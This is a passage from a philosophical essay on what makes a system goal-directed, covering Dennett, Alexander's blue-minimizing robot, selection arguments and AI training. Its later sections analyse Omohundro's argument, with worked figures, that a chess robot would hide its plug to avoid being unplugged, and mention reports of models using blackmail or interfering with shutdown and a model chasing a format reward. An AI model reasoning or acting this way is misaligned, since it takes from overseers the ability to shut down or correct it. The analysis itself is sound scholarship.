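Later writers tried to improve on the 1943 definition while keeping its neutral, physical language. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two signs of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from that state. Mammals, for example, keep their blood at about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

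The philosopher Mark Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that these signs apply to far too many systems. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back whenever someone pushes it, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, and if every system that settles into equilibrium had one, the term would be useless. Bedau considers six further conditions that might exclude the marble and similar cases.

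| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| There are at least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the blood |
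| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other |
| Apart from the balance the system itself creates, the two sets of forces are independent | The marble passes, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum can be as complicated as anyone likes |

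Bedau also considers the suggestion that a system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. This would mean that nothing had goals before there were people, and that undiscovered species have none now. It would also give the marble a goal as soon as someone cared where it stopped.

His own explanation is that the marble's behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature with an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves just as before, but its movement is now good for the creature, so the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Value in this sense requires a beneficiary with interests of its own. A plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath both need water to keep going, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant can be better or worse off.

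Value explains what it means for the marble to serve a purpose, but it does not give the marble a purpose of its own. It also leaves out systems that seem to have goals. A thermostat in an abandoned house benefits nobody, but it works exactly as it did when people lived there. Bedau could reply that thermostats normally benefit someone, but then this thermostat's goal would depend on what other thermostats do, or on what it used to do, and not on anything happening in the house.

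None of the six conditions requires the system to register how far it is from the goal. Gravity acts on the marble directly, and nothing in the bowl measures the marble's position, so there is no measurement that could be wrong. A thermostat does take a measurement, and a candle placed next to it makes the reading too high, so it turns off the heating and the room gets cold.

A thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at 20 °C. Powers argues that a natural control system, too, can organise itself only around effects on its own inputs, because its inputs contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it. Keeping the room at 20 °C is an outcome that the owner attributes to the thermostat, and the attribution is correct unless something such as a candle heats the sensor without heating the rest of the room.

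### The blue-minimizing robot

The writer Scott Alexander imagined a robot that is easy to misread in a similar way. It has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is to move forward a fixed distance, sweep the camera round, measure the colours in the image and, if the blue component passes a threshold, stop and fire at the corresponding spot before continuing.

An observer would probably say that the robot was trying to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room.

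Next, someone fits a lens that makes blue look yellow and yellow look blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the program. The module might understand the projector perfectly, and might be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow, but the robot would behave as before.

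Alexander concludes that the robot only executes behaviour and isn't minimizing anything. If a government department built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, that goal was the department's and was not in the robot's code. A 0-and-1 utility function would fit the robot's behaviour, as it would a rock's, so Alexander must mean that no short description of an outcome predicts what the robot does. "Minimize blue, except for holograms" fits its behaviour in the first room only because someone added the exception afterwards.

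The observer's description may have been wrong even before the hologram. One of Alexander's readers noticed that white light contains as much blue as pure blue light. In RGB notation, white is (255, 255, 255) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). A program that checks only the third number will also shoot at white shirts, but an observer wouldn't discover this if no white shirts were around.

Another reader, who knew control theory, replied that the robot is a control system for the number of blue objects. Its set point is zero, and it fires when the number is above zero. A heater that cannot warm a house in a blizzard still has a set point, so the robot's failure to destroy a hologram does not prove that it has no goal. A third reader suggested that a control theorist would give it the narrower goal of seeing as little blue as possible. This goal fits the robot's behavior with the lens on well,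 because the lens makes yellow objects look blue to the camera.

Alexander objected that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects, only a rule that links a stimulus to a response. The control theorist answered that a thermostat on a workbench also seems only to link a stimulus to a response, since a switch flips when its sensor is warmed or cooled past a threshold. A thermostat controls temperature only because its output affects its input through the room.

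The answer is a good one, but the robot is a weaker example of a system with an internal goal than the thermostat. A thermostat keeps heating until its sensor reaches the setting, whereas Alexander's robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue has gone. The robot gets some feedback, because it will fire again if the object is still in view on the next sweep, but it does not use the result of one shot to decide how to make another. Seeing little blue is therefore at best a borderline internal goal, and ridding the world of blue is an outcome attributed to the robot from outside.

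### Conditions for an internal goal

These cases suggest four conditions.

1. Something inside the system specifies an outcome.
2. That state helps to cause the system's actions.
3. The system changes its means as circumstances change, while the end stays the same.
4. Changing the state changes the system's behaviour in the direction that the new outcome would lead one to expect.

For a system to hold a goal, its actions must depend on an internal state *g* that specifies an outcome *X*(*g*). Over some range of circumstances *d*, the actions must vary while the result stays close to *X*(*g*). And if someone replaces *g* with *g*′, the result must move towards *X*(*g*′).

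The smoothly varying thermostat meets these conditions. Milder weather cut its heating output but barely changed the temperature at its sensor, and a higher setting raised that temperature.

The third condition is an old rule in biology. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* gives the biologist E. S. Russell's version, that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". An animal that normally uses several methods together can compensate for losing one by using the others more.

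Each condition is too weak by itself. A picture of a clean floor on the robot's lid represents an outcome but does nothing. A jammed wheel makes the robot go in circles without specifying anything. The marble reaches the bottom of the bowl by many paths. If the bowl sits on a screw that slides it along the table, turning the screw shifts the marble's resting place in a predictable direction.

The marble with the screw meets or nearly meets all four conditions, depending on what counts as specifying an outcome. One reasonable requirement is that the system compare the specified state with a record of how things are or a prediction of how they would be. A thermostat compares its setting with a reading, and a chess program compares the positions that different moves would lead to. Nothing compares the screw's position with the marble's, so by this requirement the marble system does not specify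 an outcome.

| System | Something inside specifies an outcome | It causes action | Means vary while the end stays fixed | Changing it redirects behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flowing to the sea | No | No | Yes, it flows round obstacles | There is nothing to change |
| Thermostat | Yes, the setting | Yes | Slightly, since it can only heat more or less | Yes |
| Alexander's robot | Barely, since the threshold mainly says when to fire | Yes | No, it only shoots | Partly, since a threshold for red would make it shoot red things |
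| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes, a way of scoring positions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the scores reversed it plays to lose |
| Person going out for milk | Yes, though nobody can point to the state | Yes | Yes, if one shop is shut she tries another | Yes, if she decides on cream instead she buys cream |

An ordinary chess program's goal is narrower than its owner may think. The program searches for a winning position on the board and would never try to distract its opponent, even though doing so might help it win the match.

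Some human behavior fails the test. Alexander describes a dieter who is tempted by a cookie on the table. The dieter would have no urge to press a button that moved a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed the temptation. A child who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. The dieter's urge depends on seeing the cookie, so it fails the third condition, whereas the child's ambition persists across situations.

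Alexander sometimes also requires a system to protect its goal, and says that a robot with a real goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it. This is too strict, because a heroin addict may wish to be rid of the craving and still show great ingenuity in finding heroin. A system can also pursue a goal without being able to foresee that someone might change it or work out what would follow.

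The first condition is the hardest to check. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts definitions that require an "explicit" representation of a goal, because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The condition should therefore not require that an engineer be able to read the goal directly from the system's internal state. If changing something inside the system redirects its behaviour in the right way, that is evidence of a goal, even if nobody can say how the system stores it.

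### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people who look inside a system for a state that is its goal have misunderstood what it is to have a goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it should, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves its goals if its beliefs are true.

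Assuming that a system has a goal is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. Alexander has never seen the code for the computer player in the strategy game *Civilization IV*, and he could not calculate its moves by hand even if he had. But he predicts them well by assuming that it wants to win. If he leaves a city undefended on the border, he expects an attack, and if he builds many mounted units, he expects the computer to build pikemen.

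Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it has them reliably predicts its behavior over a wide range of situations, and that there is nothing more to having them. Many people would call goals attributed in this way a convenient fiction.

One reply is that the patterns are real whether or not anyone observes them. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Any human who overheard her could predict that a car would soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could predict the same thing by enormous calculation, but they would miss that the car would have arrived by almost any route, or that a taxi would have come if the car had broken down. This also answers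 Bedau's point about undiscovered species, because their behaviour would be predictable in the same way if anyone found them.

On Dennett's view, a rock does not have goals, because attributing goals to it does not improve our predictions. He uses the example of a lectern. One could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still is the best way to do so, but this predicts nothing that we could not already predict from knowing that it is a lectern. The same applies to rivers and marbles. Nor does his view give Alexander's robot the goal of destroying blue objects, because that attribution makes a false prediction when there is a hologram in the room.

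Dennett's best evidence is that people successfully attributed goals to one another for thousands of years before anyone knew what neurons were. If having a goal required a particular kind of internal state, we would not know whether anyone had ever wanted anything until neuroscientists found that state. He accepted that something inside people explains this success, but denied that it had to take any one form, such as a list of goals in the brain.

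### Pattern or cause

Ngo accepts that the intentional stance can give useful predictions, but he thinks it works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. Alexander knew that *Civilization IV* was a game and that its programmers wanted a capable opponent. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new neural network with a trillion parameters. One reader replied that goals tend to have short descriptions, which leaves fewer candidates than it might seem. This narrows the possibilities, but less than Alexander's knowledge of the rules does.

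Ngo also objects that a system can pursue a goal badly. Suppose a beginner at chess leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may have missed the threat, or she may be losing on purpose to cheer up her younger brother. If her other moves don't show which, someone has to find out what she was thinking. Ngo therefore wants a definition that refers to a system's reasoning as well as its behaviour.

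Ngo's account separates design objectives, which are what people or a selection process shaped an agent to do well, from the agent's own goals. Insects help to sustain complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, and they don't need any concept of a society. Ngo describes this with Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". He breaks goal-directed agency down into self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale outcomes, coherence and flexibility. A system can have more or less of each. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic chooses actions by their consequences to a limited extent.

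Ngo adds that an agent's goals can only involve concepts that the agent has. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat and cold, but it can't want a better job. An observer can describe the worm's behaviour using any concepts, including ones the worm lacks.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". The AI researcher Pei Wang uses it in two senses in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. In the loose sense, a goal is a regularity that describes the stable state a system settles into or the direction in which it is developing. In the technical sense, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, records how true a statement is separately from how desirable it is, so "the dishes are clean" can be false and strongly desired at the same time. A new goal first changes these desirability values, and NARS acts only on statements that are highly desirable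 after it has considered competing goals. NARS therefore has internal goals, which its engineers can look up.

Wang treats the second sense as a special case of the first, but an observer can't always infer the statements a system is trying to make true from its overall direction. NARS derives new goals from old ones and then handles them independently, so a derived goal can persist after the original goal is gone. Wang calls this goal alienation and thinks it happens in any truly intelligent system. For example, someone may take up painting to earn money and keep painting for its own sake after she is rich. An observer who assumed she was still painting for money would expect her to stop.

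For many animals, reproduction is only an outcome that selection has favoured, and the internal goals are things like finding food or a mate. This distinction is easy to miss, even in a careful account such as Wang's, which gives "to reproduce" as an example of an original goal from which an organism derives others.

Dennett and his critics agree about Alexander's robot and the river. They disagree about a system whose behaviour fits a goal in every situation but which contains no state that specifies the goal. For example, two machines might play perfect chess and always make the same moves. One searches ahead and scores positions, while the other looks up each move in a vast table, as Block's conversation machine looks up its replies. By Dennett's criterion, both machines have the goal of winning, because assuming that goal predicts their moves equally well against any opponent. By the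 four conditions, only the machine that searches has that goal, because nothing in the other machine specifies what counts as a win.

The dispute is over whether a goal is a pattern in what a system does or one of the causes of what it does. Someone who only plays against the machines can treat it as a pattern without any disadvantage. A father who wants a machine to aim for a draw against his young daughter also needs to know how it chooses its moves. If the machine searches, he can change how it scores a draw. If it uses a table, he would have to go through the table and replace the moves. Dennett could reply that the father has merely switched to the design stance, which is the right one for altering a machine. That is fair, but he would be conceding that predicting a system's moves is not enough for someone who wants to change what it pursues.

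## Survival and efficiency as supposed goals

A system can survive or avoid waste without having a goal of doing so. Both outcomes are easy to observe, since anything that someone can study has survived so far, and whatever has lasted in a competitive setting usually wastes fairly little. People often describe these outcomes as goals, saying that every living thing aims to survive, every company aims to cut waste, and a sufficiently clever machine would aim at both.

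### Three reasons a robot might stay in working order

A household robot that returns to its dock whenever its battery runs low keeps itself working, which could have any of three explanations. The robot may have survival as a goal for its own sake. It may have survival as an instrumental goal, because it can't clean with a dead battery. Or survival may be a by-product of a circuit that turns the wheels towards the dock when the voltage drops, with nothing in the robot specifying survival or a clean floor as a goal.

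On an ordinary day, all three robots behave alike. To tell the first two apart, an engineer needs a case in which survival and cleaning require different actions. For example, a pipe bursts, and the robot can save the floor only by driving into the water to close a valve, which will destroy the robot. To pick out the third robot, the engineer must separate survival from the cue that usually accompanies it. She could rewire the dock so that it burns out any robot that connects, and let the robot being tested see this happen to another one.

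| Why the robot survives | Closing the valve would save the floor but destroy the robot | The dock now destroys robots |
|---|---|---|
| For its own sake | It stays out of the water | It avoids the dock |
| As a means to clean floors | It closes the valve if that saves more floor than it could clean later | It avoids the dock |
| As a by-product of a voltage circuit | It depends on what else its circuits respond to | It docks when the voltage drops |

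Both tests depend on the robot understanding its situation. A robot that doesn't know what water does to it might close the valve even if it valued survival above everything else.

### What makes a bee sting

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause that people confuse when they ask why an animal does something. Proximate causes are the events in the animal and its surroundings that trigger the behaviour. Ultimate causes lie in the history of selection that produced the mechanisms behind it. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south one night in late August. Shorter days and a spell of cold weather triggered its departure. Warblers evolved to respond to such cues because those that stayed north for the winter ran out of insects. A warbler that leaves while insects are still plentiful isn't making a mistake about food, because it isn't responding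 to a food shortage.

A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. The proximate causes of stinging include movement near the hive and an alarm scent from other bees. The ultimate cause is that workers rarely have offspring and pass on their genes mainly by protecting the queen, their mother, who has many. Stinging therefore helps the colony survive, even though it usually kills the bee.

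A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so her own survival can't be her highest goal. Her stinging doesn't show that the colony's survival is her highest goal either, because she is responding to cues that in the past usually meant a threat to the colony. Bees will sting a moving scrap of leather with alarm scent on it, although it threatens nobody. A beekeeper can take the honey by using smoke, which masks the scent.

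The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued more generally that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*), where fitness means success in passing on genes. Natural selection can only preserve mechanisms that worked well enough, on average, for an animal's ancestors. It cannot adjust an individual animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation.

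Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrates this with the human taste for sugar. When calories were scarce, people who liked sweet food were more likely to survive and have children. Taste buds still work the same way where chocolate is cheap and plentiful, and eating whatever tastes best can make someone ill. If the goal of taste buds were fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

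A programmer can make a searching chess program play to lose by reversing its scores. Nobody has found a comparable setting for fitness in the taste for sugar, which can persist even after someone learns all about calories. This difference counts against a reply that a defender of fitness maximisation might make, that animals may maximise fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program plays to win by executing instructions.

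The defender could say instead that organisms maximise *expected* fitness, with expectations suited to their ancestors' world. Biologists do make good predictions this way, because the predictions describe which mechanisms the ancestors passed on. They don't require the animal to expect anything about its descendants.

Selection can also produce a creature that has survival as an internal goal. A woman reads that her boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide, which she can't see or smell, and has it replaced. No ancestral cue prompts this. She acts on a description of what would kill her, and she would do something quite different about a loose stair.

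### Self-perpetuation as the only drive

Freestone takes the opposite view in *There is only one goal or drive*. He thinks goals are strictly speaking an illusion, but that if anything deserves the name, it is self-perpetuation. In his view, everything else organisms seem to pursue either contributes to self-perpetuation or tends to disappear, and he expects the same of AI.

Freestone's argument begins with the principle that things that are better at perpetuating themselves are more likely to persist. He admits that this is a tautology and applies it to "literally any system or object". By the same principle, a granite headstone outlasts a sandstone one, but that is no reason to think the granite has survival as a goal.

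He then claims that an organism which doesn't "prioritise" survival above all will cease to exist before it can achieve anything else. He also says that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible "had better put self-preservation before paperclips". Here he treats a criterion of selection as a motive. The tautology is about which things remain. Prioritising survival requires ranking it against something else, and a thing can remain without ranking anything.

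Freestone's example is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which keeps luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside. The squid supplies them with sugar, and their light hides its outline against the night sky. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a signalling chemical. In open water the chemical drifts away, but in the crowded organ it builds up until a detector inside each bacterium reacts and switches on the genes for light. This helps the bacteria survive, since glowing alone in the sea would attract predators. But the mechanism consists of a signal, a detector and a switch, none of which specifies survival. If someone poured enough of the chemical into open water, the bacteria should light up there too.

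He also argues that survival must come first because a system needs it to achieve any other goal. But a driver needs petrol to reach Paris, and getting petrol isn't the purpose of her trip. Something a system needs to achieve a goal is at most an instrumental goal, and only for a system that acts to secure it.

One of Freestone's readers pointed out that many people want sex without wanting children. Freestone answered that humans would start to disappear if enough people behaved this way. That is true, but it is a prediction about who will be left and doesn't address the reader's point about what people want.

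### Leaves, bakeries and "as if"

Economists have a similar argument about efficiency. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours were, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. The hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference shrinks or vanishes if the tree stands on a northern slope or something shades its south side. More leaves grow where there is more sun, without any leaf seeking it.

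Friedman thought that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns. An owner may set prices by habit or by chance. If those prices are close to what a maximiser would have set, the business prospers and expands. If they aren't, it loses money and can't last without outside help.

Alchian (1950) had already worked out a more careful version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He drops the assumption that firms maximise profit and treats the economy as a mechanism that selects some of their actions, not only the best, and discards the rest. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes his rule that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability", which holds regardless of how a firm made its profits.

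Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where traffic will still be moving a day later, though no traveller chose that road for its petrol. If the petrol were moved to another road, traffic would stop on the first road and start again on the second, where stranded drivers could refuel. An observer might then say that travellers had responded to the change, although they were all still on the roads they started on.

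The same thing can happen in an industry. Three bakeries each sell bread worth 100 a day and never change how they make it. They differ in how many workers they employ and how much they spend on ovens, flour and everything else.

| Bakery | Workers | Other costs | Profit at a wage of 10 | Profit at a wage of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 58 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 10 | −5 |

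When the wage rises from 10 to 13, bakery C starts to lose money and eventually closes. The average number of workers per bakery falls from 3.3 to 2.5. A theory that assumes every firm maximises profit also predicts a fall, from three workers to two, because B's three-worker method is the most profitable at the old wage and A's two-worker method is the most profitable at the new one. The "as if" explanation therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly, even though no owner calculated anything or changed methods.

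It is wrong about the amount, since bakery B survives with three workers and a profit below the maximum. It is also wrong about the timing, since a maximiser would switch methods as soon as the wage rose, whereas C carries on until its savings run out. If C had a rich owner who liked baking, it might never close.

The hypothesis about leaves fails in the same way. If a builder puts up a wall on the south side of a tree in July, leaves that could move instantly would be on the other side by the afternoon. Friedman thought that things like the kind of tree and the soil would specify where his hypothesis holds, and denied that its false assumptions help to do so. But anyone who knows that leaves reach the light by growing can tell in advance that the prediction will fail whenever the light changes faster than a tree grows.

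Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds ambiguities and inconsistencies in Friedman's essay, including in its use of "as if". The phrase can mean that a fiction is useful for prediction, or that some other process produces the same result. Alchian's followers take the second reading, which gives economists a reason to find out what that process is. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress Alchian's view that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, but that economists can model them that way because markets "adopt" the ones that fit.

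### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicts survival and efficiency on different grounds. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he means tendencies rather than needs like hunger. A system will show them unless something explicitly counteracts them, because they help with almost any goal.

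In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he derives them for a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games. If the robot can foresee this, it will give a low value to any future in which someone unplugs it, and it will prefer actions that prevent this. Let *V*ₒₙ be the number of wins it expects if it keeps running, *V*ₒff the number if someone unplugs it, *q* the chance that resisting works, and *c* the cost of resisting, measured in wins. The robot resists if

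*q*(*V*ₒₙ − *V*ₒff) > *c*

Suppose an agent wins five games a day, has 30 days left, and can give up a day's play to hide its plug, with an 80 per cent chance of success. It would win 150 games if it kept running and none if it were unplugged, so hiding the plug gains it an expected 0.8 × (150 − 0) = 120 wins. That is far more than the five it gives up, so it hides the plug.

The formula gives no value to survival itself. If the utility function counted wins by any robot, and the owner planned to replace this one with a machine that won eight games a day, *V*ₒff would be 240 and the robot would do better to let itself be unplugged. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to help the stronger. Like the second robot in the flood, such a system preserves itself only while doing so is useful. Omohundro thinks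 it will usually be useful for a long time, because a system can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

The same reasoning applies to efficiency. An improvement uses resources once and benefits the system for the rest of its life. If the robot gives up two days of play to speed up its search and then wins six games a day instead of five, it wins 168 games in 30 days instead of 150. With only eight days left, it would win 36 instead of 40, so it should not make the improvement. A robot that valued efficiency for its own sake would work on speeding up its search even on its last day.

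Omohundro also expects such a system to divide its resources so that one more unit would add the same expected utility wherever it was used. He calls this the resource balance principle. Suppose the robot has 100 hours of computing time and wins 10√*s* + 5√*t* games if it spends *s* hours searching for moves and *t* hours studying opponents. An extra hour of searching adds about 5/√*s* wins, and an extra hour of studying adds about 2.5/√*t*. These are equal when *s* = 80 and *t* = 20, which gives about 112 wins, compared with 106 for an even split.

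Friedman's firms satisfy much the same condition, because he describes them as expanding each activity until its marginal cost equals its marginal revenue. The robot calculates the balance, but competition can push an industry towards it without anyone calculating. So an observer who finds resources in balance can't tell from this alone whether anything was aiming at efficiency. Seeing the response to a sudden change would help the observer tell. If studying opponents became twice as useful overnight, the calculating robot would change its timetable the next morning. In a population of robots with fixed timetables, the average timetable would change only as owners scrapped the robots with worse ones.

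Omohundro's conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The system has a goal and acts on it.
2. It can predict how its actions will affect the world, including its own future operation.
3. It chooses the actions that it predicts will best serve the goal.
4. Staying in operation, or having more resources, would serve the goal, and nothing else the system values outweighs this.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition includes the first and third premises. The talk introduces the second when it discusses how systems might modify themselves.

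Omohundro starts with a system that already has some goal other than survival and works out what it would do to achieve that goal. The criticism of by-products is that nobody can infer a goal of survival just from the fact that a system survives. His derivation doesn't rely on that inference, so the criticism doesn't affect it. Anyone who applies the derivation to a particular system still has to show that the premises hold for that system. A thermostat meets the conditions for an internal goal, but it can't predict what will happen to the room if someone disconnects it, so it does nothing to stop them.

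Omohundro argues that advanced systems will increasingly satisfy the premises. He says that competitors punish only the irrational habits they have learned to exploit, but a system that can redesign itself has a reason to remove every weakness it can find. It also has a reason to write out its utility function explicitly, so that later versions of itself will serve its present goals. This explains how a rough planner might become a better one, but not how a system without a goal would acquire a goal, because its reasons for redesigning itself come from a goal it already has.

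### Selection for usefulness

The technologist Eric Drexler accepts Omohundro's kind of inference but questions whether AI systems satisfy its first premise by default. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that people expect intelligent machines to preserve themselves because every intelligence they know came from evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to maintain itself can't pass anything on. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. The system's own persistence doesn't count as success at any of these levels.

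Drexler compares the result to domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did and depend on people to look after them. He expects AI systems to show "responsive agency", applying intelligence to tasks when people assign them. He adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its utility function counts all the games it will ever win.

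Drexler allows for one way an AI system could acquire something like a survival drive. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and pursue long-term aims, and they may reproduce this behaviour when the context prompts it. He thinks these learned patterns are easier to change than a drive that everything else is organised around, but he offers little evidence for this.

The essay is a good argument against assuming that AI systems want survival for its own sake. It is a weaker argument against their seeking survival as a means to another goal, since pursuing a goal can be what makes a system useful. A firm that wanted a machine to run a warehouse for a month would prefer one that detected a fault in its power supply and got it fixed. By selecting for usefulness, the firm would also be selecting for a machine that keeps itself running.

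John Clark made a related reply on a mailing list the day after the essay appeared. He argued that an intelligent system knows it can't achieve anything it wants while it is switched off, so nobody should be surprised if it tries to stay on. He also denied that any intelligent system has a permanent goal, and said that temporary ones are enough to make it act. Clark assumes that the system wants something, which is the point in dispute. But he is right that the derivation doesn't need a permanent goal, since a temporary goal gives a system a reason to stay on for as long as the goal lasts.

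Clark also pointed to reports of AI systems that used blackmail to avoid being turned off. In 2025, commentators disagreed over whether language models that interfered with their own shutdown were showing self-preservation or following ambiguous instructions.

In the 2023 essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argued that systems that can carry out long, difficult tasks will tend to want things, at least in the sense that they keep steering towards some result when obstacles get in the way. A reader objected that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to carry it out. A defender of the essay replied that this changed the question. Even if the reader didn't want the world destroyed, the defender argued, he presumably wanted something, if only to win the argument, or he wouldn't have made the plan.

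That answer works for a person but doesn't settle what a planning program must want. A route planner can work out a journey without caring whether anyone makes it. Soares's argument is stronger for a system that has to carry out its plan and revise it when things go wrong, because it would stop at the first closed road if it didn't respond to the gap between the present state and the intended result.

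In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry sides with Drexler. He suggests that people use the word "goal" for both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems, and that only the drives involve a desire for self-preservation. This may be right as a description of motives, but Omohundro's chess robot has a narrow target and no desire to live, and it still hides its plug. Protection against a system with a narrow target comes from the target being short-lived, or from the system being unable to foresee or prevent its own shutdown.

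*The Resource Frame*, Drexler's January 2026 revision of the essay, says explicitly that arguments like Omohundro's are correct given their conditions. It also claims that the burden of proof is unequal, because someone who thinks that high capability inevitably brings dangerous agency has to show this for every sufficiently capable AI, whereas Drexler has to show only that some designs avoid it. This is a fair answer to a claim of inevitability, but it doesn't answer people who merely expect firms to build goal-pursuing systems because customers want them. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, interprets him as saying that such systems are possible but that AI need not depend on them to transform the world, and admits that he doesn't address many important questions.

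Drexler's argument also assumes that people remain in control of selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned that natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else" if developers program them incorrectly. The paper doubts that even ruthless competition between companies would have this effect while people plan which systems to keep. But it agrees that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger. Usefulness to people would then no longer determine which systems lasted. Habits that helped a system copy itself could spread, as stinging did among bees, before any AI had survival as a goal.

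## Training objectives and the goals a trained system acquires

Developers choose how a system is scored during training, but they don't write a goal into it. Training changes the system's internal numbers until it scores well. Someone who knows the scoring rule still has to find out whether those numbers amount to a goal and, if so, which one.

### How a score changes a learner

Suppose a household robot comes across a sock and can either pick it up or drive round it. One adjustable number, θ, determines the probability *P* that it picks the sock up:

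*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶿ)

When θ is 0, the probability is one half. The robot learns by a policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning. It acts, its owner presses a button that gives a reward *R*, and the training program changes θ. If the robot picked the sock up, the new value is

θ′ = θ + *R*(1 − *P*)

Here 1 − *P* is the rate at which the logarithm of *P* rises with θ. A reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. A second reward, for a second sock, raises them to 0.88 and 71 per cent. If the owner then throws the button away, the robot will still pick up 71 per cent of the socks it meets. θ measures the robot's tendency to pick up socks and doesn't represent the reward or a tidy floor.

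A large neural network has billions of such numbers, and training may well arrange some of them into a description of a tidy floor, or even of reward. The method doesn't require such a description, because it uses only the action and the score.

The same mechanism explains a failure that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes in language models. A developer rewards a model both for solving problems correctly and for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are too hard, no attempt earns the correctness reward, so that reward never reinforces any behavior. Boxed answers earn the format reward every time, so the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. *What Broke & Why* describes the model as chasing the reward it can reach, but the update rule would have the same effect on a model with no notion of a score.

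In a hand-written planner, a programmer internalises the performance measure, in Russell and Norvig's sense, by writing it into the code. Nobody does this for a trained system, and two things can go wrong. First, the score may not match the wishes of the robot's owner, because she wants a tidy floor but rewards the robot for collecting socks. Second, even if the score is perfect, training may leave the robot with a reflex for lifting soft objects, or with the goal of filling the laundry basket.

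### Optimised and optimising

In 2019 the AI researcher Vladimir Mikulik argued that people often confuse systems that have been optimised with systems that optimise. Engineers have refined the bottle cap until it seals well, but a bottle cap isn't trying to do anything. Natural selection has made people good at reproducing, yet few of them pursue reproduction for its own sake. He asked whether a trained system resembles the bottle cap, the people or neither.

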